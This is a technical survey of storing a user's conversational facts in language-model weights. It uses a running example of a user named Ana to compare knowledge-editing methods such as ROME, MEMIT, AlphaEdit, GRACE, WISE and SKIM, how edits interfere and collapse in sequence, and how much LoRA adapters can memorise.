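| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |

According to Ren and colleagues, the edited model often produced the right next token, but its reasoning then returned to the old fact. In some cases it generated a false explanation to reconcile the two. For Ana, the model might start with "Porto" and then return to Lisbon as it reasons.

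ROME's score on unrelated questions is harder to interpret because the paper's definition doesn't match its numbers. The paper defines the score as the share of answers that stay the same, which would be 100 for an unedited model, but the unedited model scored 15.5, so the column must show the share of correct answers. A fall from 15.5 to 3.0 after one edit would be serious damage. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits on ordinary models, so the damage may be specific to models that write long chains of reasoning, where an error in one step can cause errors in later ones. ROME's higher score on rephrased prompts may well be chance, since nearly all the study's scores on original and rephrased prompts are whole numbers, which suggests it used only about 100 questions.

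Other studies from 2026 still report high scores. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited Google's Gemma3-12B with the corrected version of ROME and got 95.4% on original prompts and 88.0% on rephrased ones, but only 52.0% on questions about the edit's consequences. They used the same question collection as Ren and colleagues, but a different model and probably a different standard of scoring. Both studies used small models from 2025. Editing requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading closed models.

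### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Tracing where GPT-J stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. This goes against the assumption behind the choice of layer, that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts by tracing how much each layer contributed to each fact and measuring how well a ROME edit worked there. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

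That 94.7% is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation is probably just the difference between the last layer and the others. Edits succeeded over 96% of the time at every other layer tested. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they tested rephrasings, similar subjects or GPT-2 XL. A rank-one change is apparently strong enough to override what other layers contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect that a working rank-one edit should exist in feed-forward layers between the parts of a model that pass on a feature, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

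Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it serves a different purpose from choosing where to edit. It shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while a developer wants to know where a change would work best. Tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. On average, edits to GPT-2 XL in the original ROME study also carried over to rephrasings best around layer 18, near the traced site. The disagreement appears when researchers compare individual facts.

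Tracing is also unstable for individual facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three wordings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower and Paris identified layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports that tracing closely matched the best editing layers in one model, LLaDA, but that the match depends on the model.

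A developer probably doesn't need to trace each fact. Datta and colleagues tested every layer and found that editing the same layer for every fact in a model usually worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. Tracing doesn't always find that fixed layer. On a set of biographies, Gemma3-12B scored 85.4% with the best fixed layer and 68.2% with the traced one. Their method compares how the old and new answers would each change a layer's weights, and on average it chose slightly better layers for GPT-2 XL than tracing did. Doubt about tracing therefore weakens the claim that an edit replaces a fact where it is stored, but it is much weaker evidence that editing can't work.

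### Turning Ana's messages into edits

Past conversations seldom contain a ready-made subject, relation and target. Piao, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization* that editing methods require someone to supply the target and know the cue that should retrieve it. In a conversation, nobody has marked which part of a message matters, and nobody knows what the later question will be. If Ana writes in May that she has moved to Porto and misses her old flat, a person or another model has to decide that "Ana lives in Porto" is the fact to keep.

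The subject of the edit is also a problem, because Ana refers to herself as "I". An edit with "I" as its subject would affect every user who shares the model. Using "Ana" instead avoids this, but her question "Where do I live?" doesn't contain the name that produces the key, so the software would have to rewrite the question or put her name in the context.

The triple "Ana, lives in, Porto" leaves out the date, her earlier home in Lisbon, and whether she was certain about the move or only planning it. MEMIT doesn't allow a batch to contain two requests with the same subject and relation but different targets, so one batch can't record both Lisbon and Porto as her home. A developer could create relations such as "lived in March in", but each additional detail would need another edit. These edits could interfere with one another because they would all use nearly the same key, which depends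 on "Ana" and not on the relation.

The update itself needs only one statement of a fact, so Pink and colleagues seem too harsh when they say that knowledge editing can't learn from a single exposure. Their claim is fairer for the whole process, because someone first has to extract that statement from the conversation.

Ren and colleagues also tested events, which are closer to a past conversation than single facts are. They used GPT-4o to process descriptions of events involving several people and attributes, and represented each event as several questions and answers. Most methods that change the weights did poorly even after a single edit, while retrieval got the best results in nearly every setting. Storing an account of how Ana came to live in Porto would likewise take many edits, and they would have to agree with one another.

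## Many edits in sequence, and a dialogue stored by editing

Storing Ana's three messages takes several edits, and storing a year of conversations with her could take hundreds. ROME and MEMIT, applied to one fact after another, can ruin a model within a hundred edits and usually do so within a few thousand. Some methods from 2026 keep most of their facts after 20,000 edits or more, at least on the usual tests, but someone still has to supply the facts. SKIM, a method from October 2026, picks the facts out of a dialogue automatically. It recalled an average of 63.1% of 32 stored turns.

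### Why edits interfere

Suppose a layer stores two facts under the keys $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8,0.6)$, both of length one. It should add $d_1$ to its output for the first key and $d_2$ for the second. In the simplest form of ROME, each edit is a rank-one matrix, $d_1k_1^\top$ or $d_2k_2^\top$. If a developer computes both from the original weights and adds them up, the layer returns

$$k_1 \to d_1 + 0.8\,d_2, \qquad k_2 \to 0.8\,d_1 + d_2$$

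because $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.8$. Each key gets its own value plus 80% of the other one.

In practice, ROME computes the second edit after making the first, so it allows for what the layer already returns at $k_2$. It writes only $d_2 - 0.8d_1$ there, and the layer then returns

$$k_1 \to 0.36\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2, \qquad k_2 \to d_2$$

The newest fact is now exact, but the second edit has overwritten most of the first. Testing each fact right after its own edit would not reveal this loss.

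Solving for both facts together recovers each value exactly. The only matrix that returns $d_1$ for $k_1$ and $d_2$ for $k_2$ is

$$\Delta = d_1\,(1,\,-\tfrac{4}{3}) + d_2\,(0,\,\tfrac{5}{3})$$

Solving for both edits together changes the weights more. It adds $-1.33d_1 + 1.67d_2$ to the output for a third fact with the key $(0,1)$, whereas the two separate edits would have added only $0.6d_2$. The more similar the two keys are, the larger the change has to be, and if they are identical there is no exact solution. ROME gives "Ana lives in" and "Ana is allergic to" the same key because it takes the key from her name alone.

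### Gradual, then sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited sets of 1,000 false statements from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one at a time and never editing the same subject twice. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its answers about similar subjects got worse. At the breaking point, it forgot nearly all its edits at once and could no longer do simple tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

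The edited layer's weights had drifted slowly from their original values and then changed abruptly. Gupta and colleagues argue that the other layers can't use the output of a layer that has changed so much.

A single ROME edit could cause the jump. Even on an unedited model, one of these "disabling edits" broke the model and changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* reproduces the failure with an edit that places China in Antarctica. The edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 50-fold. The number that ROME divides by, $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$, was outside its normal range by a factor of about a thousand. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reworked the computation, and GPT-J then kept its performance on other tasks over a long series of edits. Part of the sudden collapse was therefore specific to the original ROME.

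Gupta and colleagues found no disabling edits of this kind with MEMIT, but GPT-J still collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits. Other models collapse after fewer edits. *WISE* tested LLaMA-2-7B on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original prompts after 1 to 1,000 edits, then the scores on rephrased and unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits.

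| Method | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Rephrased | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 | 64 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT, in sequence | 84 | 58 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| MEMIT, in one batch | 84 | 75 | 76 | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 99 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 98 | 94 | 90 | 77 | 72 | 100 |

The two MEMIT rows are the most informative. The model held most of the 1,000 facts when MEMIT wrote them together, so limited capacity can't explain its 4% score when MEMIT wrote them in sequence.

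A model may still store a fact that it gets wrong after later edits. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model got wrong after twenty later writes were still detectable in the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

### Null-space projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect existing knowledge by limiting the directions in which an edit can change a layer. They collect a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions those keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A matrix $P$ projects every edit onto these directions. Since $PK_0$ is then close to zero,

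$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

and the layer's output for the sampled facts hardly changes. The method then fits the new facts within this space, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. Ana's edit did the same in two dimensions when it added nothing to Anna's output, at the cost of a weaker effect on the rephrased question.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores and continued to 10,000 edits. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact:

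| Method and number of edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME, 2,000 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

CounterFact only measures which of two answers a model gives the higher probability, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50. By that standard, ROME and MEMIT did badly after 2,000 edits, and AlphaEdit scored no better than chance after 5,000. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's specificity was already 22 points below the unedited model's, because its projection protects only the sampled keys, not every similar subject.

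The scores after 5,000 edits are suspicious, however. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored 48% or 49% on efficacy at that point, but GPT-J scored 97.8% after 10,000. It must then have answered at least 95% of the first 5,000 facts correctly, so either it regained thousands of facts that nobody had written again or the measurement at 5,000 was faulty. The loss of general ability is better evidence of damage. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

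AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 within 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models' layers don't fit the method's assumptions. Even where the scores matched those in the original study, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, though the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the published code.

### Modules beside the weights

GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, avoids the problem by never changing the original weights. It attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry contains a key, a value and a radius. The key is the model's internal state on a prompt whose answer needs correcting. The value is a vector trained to make the model give the right answer. For a new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the prompt's state lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last token. Otherwise the layer works as before.

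GRACE can change a key's radius as edits arrive. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between them. On T5, a small question-answering model, 137 keys were enough for 1,000 edits. Correcting 1,392 sentences with GPT-2 XL took 1,341 keys, because nearly every sentence had a different answer.

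A narrow radius protects unrelated questions but misses rephrasings, while a wide one catches rephrasings but affects unrelated questions. Adding text to the prompt also changes the model's hidden state, which can move it outside the radius. Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b write its own answers after single GRACE edits, and it got 99.6% right when the prompt exactly matched the stored one but 3.6% when task instructions surrounded the same question. With ROME, accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 85.1%.

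WISE also leaves the original weights alone. It copies one feed-forward matrix, $W$, and trains the copy, $W'$, on the edits. To decide which one to use for a question, it computes

$$\|(W' - W)\,a\|$$

where $a$ is the layer's internal state. Training makes this number large for edited facts and small for unrelated text, and WISE switches to the copy when the number is above a threshold. To reduce interference, it splits the edits into groups, trains each group on a different random subset of the weights, and merges the results. The copy can adapt to rephrasings, which explains the 72% in the table against GRACE's 8%. But in Yang and colleagues' test with task instructions, WISE got only 59.2% right after a single edit, so 77% after 1,000 edits is probably too optimistic for an assistant.

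WISE's copy is clearly parametric memory, but GRACE's codebook is borderline. The *WISE* paper calls the codebook non-parametric because it memorises queries and looks them up. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines weight memory as information written into parameters that the model recalls without retrieving external context. GRACE retrieves a trained vector rather than text. Since the source text never enters the input, the codebook fits the definition of parametric memory used here, but its failures resemble those of a search system. *User as Engram* (2026) similarly separates personal facts, writing each one to its own address and leaving the shared weights unchanged.

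### From 10,000 edits to 500,000

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found a way to get the joint solution while facts arrive one at a time. Their method keeps a matrix that summarises all keys so far and updates it with each new key:

$$A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda\,k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top$$

The matrix stays the same size however many edits it covers. It can be used with the original and current weights to compute the result of making all the edits in a single batch. Liu and colleagues also derive limits on how large the edited weights can become. With ordinary MEMIT, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. With a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of that number. With their method, it stays constant.

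They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original CounterFact prompts but only 49.0% of the rephrased ones. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. In the same setting, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit had done well after that many edits in Fang and colleagues' tests, but they made the edits in batches of 100 and so changed the weights only 20 times. A conversation is closer to the harder setting of single edits, because its facts arrive one by one. The equivalence with a batch is exact only when the keys and targets stay fixed, and they don't when an edit to one layer changes the inputs of the next.

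*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the longest sequences of edits. Its method, StableEdit, computes each edit from the gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should change. It rescales every gradient using statistics from all earlier edits, so that no shared direction builds up. After 20,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B answered 90.6% of the original ZsRE prompts correctly and 88.4% of the rephrased ones. MEMIT scored 0.1%. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, StableEdit still scored 72.4% and 66.9%.

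Ma and colleagues write that performance collapses without the rescaling. In their test on Mistral-7B, however, the scores without it were 39.1, 38.2 and 41.6, all within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. The edits apparently had no effect, whereas in earlier studies editing ruined the models.

High scores on stored prompts also don't measure how well a model can use the facts. After about 20,000 StableEdit edits, Mistral-7B answered 37.2% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 29.9% without the rescaling. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the gap between teacher-forced scores and free answers widens as edits accumulate. *HiEdit* (2026), whose method chooses different layers for different facts, gives only selected examples of correct free answers after 20,000 edits.

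### Damage that edit scores miss

A model can pass every test of its edits and still do no better than guessing on general knowledge questions. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT on Mistral-7B, the MMLU score fell to between 21% and 28%, where guessing gives 25%. The edits' success rate stayed at 100% throughout. Anand estimated the statistics behind MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a fifth of the usual sample, which may have made them less stable.

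MEMIT did much less damage to Qwen2.5-7B, whose MMLU score fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%, but the edited model was worse at answering questions from conflicting documents about facts nobody had edited. When Anand gave it a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, editing lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4%. Ordinary searches would seldom return such a bad mixture, but an assistant that stores some of Ana's facts in its weights and retrieves others as text has to resolve the same kind of conflict whenever its notes contain both Lisbon and Porto.

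Ren and colleagues suggest why a small edit can have wide effects. In some directions, a layer's output hardly varies from one text to another, so even a small change can be much larger than anything later layers normally receive. They measure this as

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c|}{\sigma}$$

where $c$ is the change in one direction and $\sigma$ measures how much the output varies in that direction over $n$ texts. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest $\sigma$ is 40 million times the smallest. They don't assume that the model uses the weak directions for anything important, so the formula identifies a vulnerability but doesn't prove that it causes the collapse.

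*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models with negated statements and fact-checking questions, and concludes that many successful edits rely on shortcuts that produce the target answer without the model learning the fact. If an edit makes "Porto" likely after almost anything about Ana's home, the model may also say "Porto" when asked where she doesn't live.

### How SKIM stores a conversation

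Unlike these methods, which all start from a ready-made fact, SKIM, by Piao and colleagues, starts from what the user said. The model stores a message without access to the later question or its answer, and at recall it receives only the question.

First, the model lists short phrases, or spans, from the message that might be worth remembering. SKIM adds quoted titles and capitalised names, then ranks the spans. A span ranks higher if the model can recover it from questions the model itself wrote about it. Unusual spans also rank higher, because a later question is more likely to concern a rare detail. SKIM keeps several spans per message because there is no way to tell which one the user will ask about.

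Next, the model writes questions that each span would answer. If the span is "Serenity Yoga", one question is "Which studio do I practice at?" For a question $q$ about span $s$ in message $u$, SKIM computes

$$\mu(q,s) = \log p(s \mid q,u) - \max_{s' \neq s}\log p(s' \mid q,u)$$

and keeps the questions with the highest scores. These are the ones that point most clearly to their own span and not to another phrase in the message. It also adds simple variants, for example with "What" in place of "Which".

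Each question then supplies a key, which is the state entering the second matrix of one feed-forward layer just before the answer. As in ROME, a short search finds the value that makes the model produce the span. SKIM puts all keys into a matrix $K$ and all values into $D$, and solves for them jointly:

$$\Delta W = D\,(K^\top K + \lambda I)^{-1}K^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ keeps the change small but makes the fit less exact. The message can then be discarded, and a later question should produce a state close to one of the stored keys.

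This solves two of the problems with Ana's edits. The key depends on the whole question, so her home and her allergy no longer share a key, and "Where do I live?" works without her name. But every other user of the model who asked that question would also get Ana's answer, so she would need her own copy of $\Delta W$.

### Recall of 32 facts

Piao and colleagues tested SKIM on five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used messages from LongMemEval and the benchmark's own questions, which SKIM hadn't seen. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer and a second model judged that the two meant the same thing. The table shows recall with 32 stored messages.

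| Condition | Recall, % |
|---|---|
| Conversation kept in the key-value cache | about 90–100 |
| Edit made from the true answer and true question | about 90–100 |
| Edit made from the true answer and the model's own questions | 91.3 on average |
| SKIM | 63.1 on average, from 46.9 to 75.0 |
| No memory | 3.1–15.6 |

Qwen3-14B did best, with 24 of 32 facts. A model without any memory got at most five, so SKIM does store something. The third row shows that the model's own questions work well as keys. Most of the loss came from choosing what to store.

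The researchers traced all 59 failures across the five models. In 22 cases the right phrase never became a candidate, and in another 22 SKIM stored a different phrase from the same message. In the remaining 15, the model reached the right value but gave a faulty answer. None of the failures came from retrieving the wrong fact. Recall was 81.1% for proper nouns but only 36.9% for descriptions such as "a lighter shade of gray". Like a summary, SKIM has to select what to keep before the question is known.

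### What 33 facts can't test

Only 33 facts were available, all from one type of LongMemEval question, about something the user said in a single session. The researchers removed every question with a numerical answer because, they explain, SKIM's ranking seldom picks dates and counts, and the model rarely reproduces the exact digits. Summaries often lose details like the date of Ana's move too. With 32 facts, the best model's 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way.

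The test was also easier than a real conversation because SKIM received only the messages that contained an answer. In practice, it would also have to store phrases and questions from every other message, and those could interfere with the useful ones.

Recall fell from nearly 100% with four facts to 63.1% with 32, but interference between facts may not be the cause. Failures to pick the right phrase don't depend on how many other facts the layer holds, and no question retrieved the wrong fact. The facts that SKIM stored last also included more descriptions, which were harder to recall at any position. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many facts the layer could hold.

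None of the questions involved a fact that had changed. Suppose Ana's messages from March and May both produce the question "Where do I live?", the first with the value for Lisbon and the second with the value for Porto. With two identical keys and a small $\lambda$, the joint solution returns the average of the two values. The newer value gets no extra weight, because the order of the messages doesn't affect the result. To store only Porto, someone would have to find the March entry, remove it and solve again.

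Piao and colleagues also require the edit to leave the model's general behaviour intact, but they report no test of this. Anand's results suggest that such a test is needed.

### The record outside the model

SKIM's recall was the same whether the messages arrived one at a time or all at once, because SKIM discards its previous edit each time and solves again from the original weights with every key and value so far. This prevents later edits from overwriting earlier ones, but the system has to keep a growing record of keys and values outside the model. The solve also takes longer as the record grows, although one of the researchers' own conditions is that storing a message shouldn't take more resources as messages accumulate.

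The edited model stays the same size and can answer without the record or the old conversation. But the record takes up far more space than the text it came from. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096, so one pair takes about 74 KB at the precision SKIM uses for the solve, compared with perhaps 100 bytes for the original sentence.

A fixed-size summary like Liu and colleagues' would stop this growth. SKIM could keep the running sums $KK^\top$ and $DK^\top$, which are enough to compute the same solution. For Llama-3-8B the sums would take about 1 GB, so they would save space only after about 14,000 pairs. They would also make the Lisbon fact harder to remove, because the system could subtract it only if it still had the fact's key and value or could recompute them.

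## How much a low-rank adapter can hold

SKIM computes its change to the weights with a formula, whereas a LoRA adapter learns its change through ordinary training and usually alters every layer of the model a little. A common-sized adapter can hold far more information than a user's messages contain. How much of that information the model recalls depends heavily on how long it is trained and how the training text is worded, and a model that can recite a stored fact may still fail to reason with it.

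### The formula and the size of the file

For each weight matrix $W$ that the developer adapts, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the matrix and $h$ is the output. If $W$ turns $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers, $A$ first squeezes $x$ down to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those to $d_{\text{out}}$. The rank $r$ is typically between 1 and a few hundred. The pair of matrices has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters, while $W$ has $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$.

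Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. They start $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$, across all the adapted matrices, to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(u,y)}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid u,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $u$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that should follow it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token of $y$ given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens. For raw text, there is no prompt and $y$ is the whole passage.

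The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices. A ROME edit adds one such matrix to one layer. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B adds 16 of them to each of 224 matrices, though training finds them in many small steps rather than solving for them directly.

The size of the file follows from the model's dimensions, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists. Llama's feed-forward network has three matrices. Its key and value outputs are each 1,024 numbers long, because it has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each.

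| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward, up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward, down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

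With 32 layers, each unit of rank adds about 2.6 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter has about 42 million parameters, half a percent of the model, and takes up 84 MB at 2 bytes per parameter, as much as the key-value cache for 640 tokens. The adapter stays the same size no matter how many messages it stores.

A developer can add $BA$ to $W$ after training, and the model then runs as fast as the original. For an assistant with many users, keeping the adapters separate makes more sense. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, one server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them together.

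### Two to three bits per parameter

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can store by training adapters on random text, which no model could guess. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in fewer bits than that, the adapter must have stored the difference. The researchers added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing.

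On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, while training all the weights stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, the 84 MB adapter for Llama-3.1-8B would hold about 10 MB of information. A history of 100,000 tokens is only 0.4 MB as plain text. Tan and colleagues didn't test models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, so the 10 MB figure is an extrapolation, but the history would fit even if the true capacity were ten times smaller.

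How much an adapter can store also depends on which matrices it adapts. With the same number of parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention matrices, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B more than four times as much. Thinking Machines Lab also found that adapters on attention alone did worse at equal size. This fits Meng and colleagues' choice of the feed-forward network for their edits. Hu, Shen and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but they aimed to teach tasks and left the feed-forward network for later work.

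An adapter may fail to learn a fact even when it has room for it. Tan and colleagues also hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers among ordinary training examples. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, and the identifiers came to under 1,000 bits in total. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an identifier that occurred once, 18.9 bits if it occurred four times, and 23.8 if it occurred 16 times. Reinforcement learning on the same data stored nothing, because the model almost never produced the right identifier and so never earned a reward for it. Ana mentions her allergy only once, so an adapter trained on her unedited messages for a few passes might store very little of that fact.

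### Phone numbers and false facts

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested how much a model can recall. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts from two datasets. PhoneBook consists of invented names and phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every character is right. CounterFact, the collection of false statements used in the editing experiments, is scored more leniently, since the model only has to assign the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

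Higher-rank adapters recalled more on both. At any given rank, accuracy held up as the researchers added facts and then dropped sharply, and it dropped earlier at lower ranks. Back and colleagues conclude that an adapter has a finite capacity set by its rank. The adapters that could handle the largest load per parameter had a low rank, such as 4.

### Full, or undertrained?

The sharp drop is real, but the adapters probably weren't full. A PhoneBook entry, with its question and answer, takes about 30 tokens, so 20,000 tokens contain about 670 entries. Each entry's ten random digits carry 33 bits, for a total of about 22,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on all layers has 5.2 million parameters and, at Tan and colleagues' rate, could hold more than 10 million bits.

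The amount of training is a likelier cause. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for the same 1,500 steps of 8 examples, or 12,000 examples in total, so adapters given more facts had less practice on each one. If each example is one entry, the model saw each phone number about 360 times at the smallest load and 18 times at the largest. A low rank could still make matters worse even if the adapter isn't strictly full. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a data set is too large for an adapter, learning becomes less efficient, starting earlier at lower ranks, but the loss doesn't hit a floor. *Bits That Count* also reports limits, in terms of data and parameter count, that predict when LoRA will do worse than training all the weights.

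A test with much longer training supports this reading. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) added a rank-64 adapter with 3.5 million parameters to the feed-forward network of a single layer in Llama-3.1-8B. With a modified training method and up to 800 passes over the data, the model reproduced every one of about 8,000 phone numbers. In Back and colleagues' largest PhoneBook test, a rank-32 adapter with 84 million parameters couldn't reliably store roughly 2,000 numbers, but by the same estimate it was trained on each number only about six times.

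Low ranks also seem more efficient partly because the test stopped at 20,000 tokens. If a rank-4 adapter could hold 2,000 tokens, a rank-1,024 adapter would have to hold 512,000 to match it per parameter, far more than the test could measure. Tan and colleagues trained for longer and gave each adapter more than it could store. They found that the higher rank stored more per parameter, with 3.4 bits at rank 16 compared with 2.4 at rank 1.

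The same caution applies to a proposal to split the facts among several small adapters. Back and colleagues divided 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook among eight rank-4 adapters and always activated the right one. The eight did far better than a single rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters. But if each small adapter was trained for 1,500 steps, as the listed settings suggest, the eight together got eight times as much training as the single adapter.

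An adapter that has to learn more facts needs a higher rank, more training or both. But if an adapter fails to recall a fact, that is a reason to train it for longer before increasing its rank.

### Questions and answers instead of raw text

Unlike phone numbers, conversations and documents don't come as neat pairs. For a more realistic test, Back and colleagues took the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 30 questions about each. Some of these PaperQA questions are about a single detail, and others are about the reasoning that connects the paper's claims. They then trained rank-16 adapters on the introductions in several forms, including question-answer pairs, summaries and rewrites written by GPT-4.1, which also scored the answers from 0 to 10.

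| Training text for each paper | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 3.187 | 4.587 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.893 | 5.409 | 1,401 |
| Original and 40 pairs | 6.300 | 5.371 | 1,841 |
| 8 summaries and 40 pairs | 6.380 | 5.662 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites and 40 pairs | 6.650 | 5.427 | 3,004 |
| All four forms | 6.822 | 5.614 | 4,088 |

The judge is instructed to give 1 to 3 points to an answer that is on topic but wrong, and 7 to 9 to one that is mostly right. Llama's average after training on raw text was barely above the range for wrong answers. With the same size of adapter, its average came close to the "mostly right" range after training on all four forms.

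The loss function may explain this. Training on raw text teaches the model to continue a passage from its earlier part. A later question comes without that passage, so the model lacks the cue it learned to use. Question-answer pairs train the model on the kind of cue it will get, which is why SKIM has the model write questions about each message. Rewrites and summaries add more wordings, so the answer depends less on any single one.

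Back and colleagues acknowledge that the question-answer pairs resemble the test, which explains some of the gain. The 40 training questions and 30 test questions cover fewer than 1,000 tokens of text, so they must often overlap, even though different models wrote the two sets. The adapter may also have learned to give short, direct answers, which the judge rewards. The effect varied by model, with Qwen gaining only 0.8 points from the pairs and Llama gaining 2.7. Adding the original text to the pairs didn't help Qwen.

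The results also depend on which model writes the pairs. Llama scored lower with 20 pairs per paper that it wrote itself than with 20 written by GPT-4.1. An assistant that runs on a small model and has to turn Ana's messages into training data by itself would have the same problem.

If Fan and colleagues trained their *Hamlet* adapter on the raw script, it had the same disadvantage as the adapter that scored 3.187 here, and its low scores are weak evidence of what an adapter could do with better training text.

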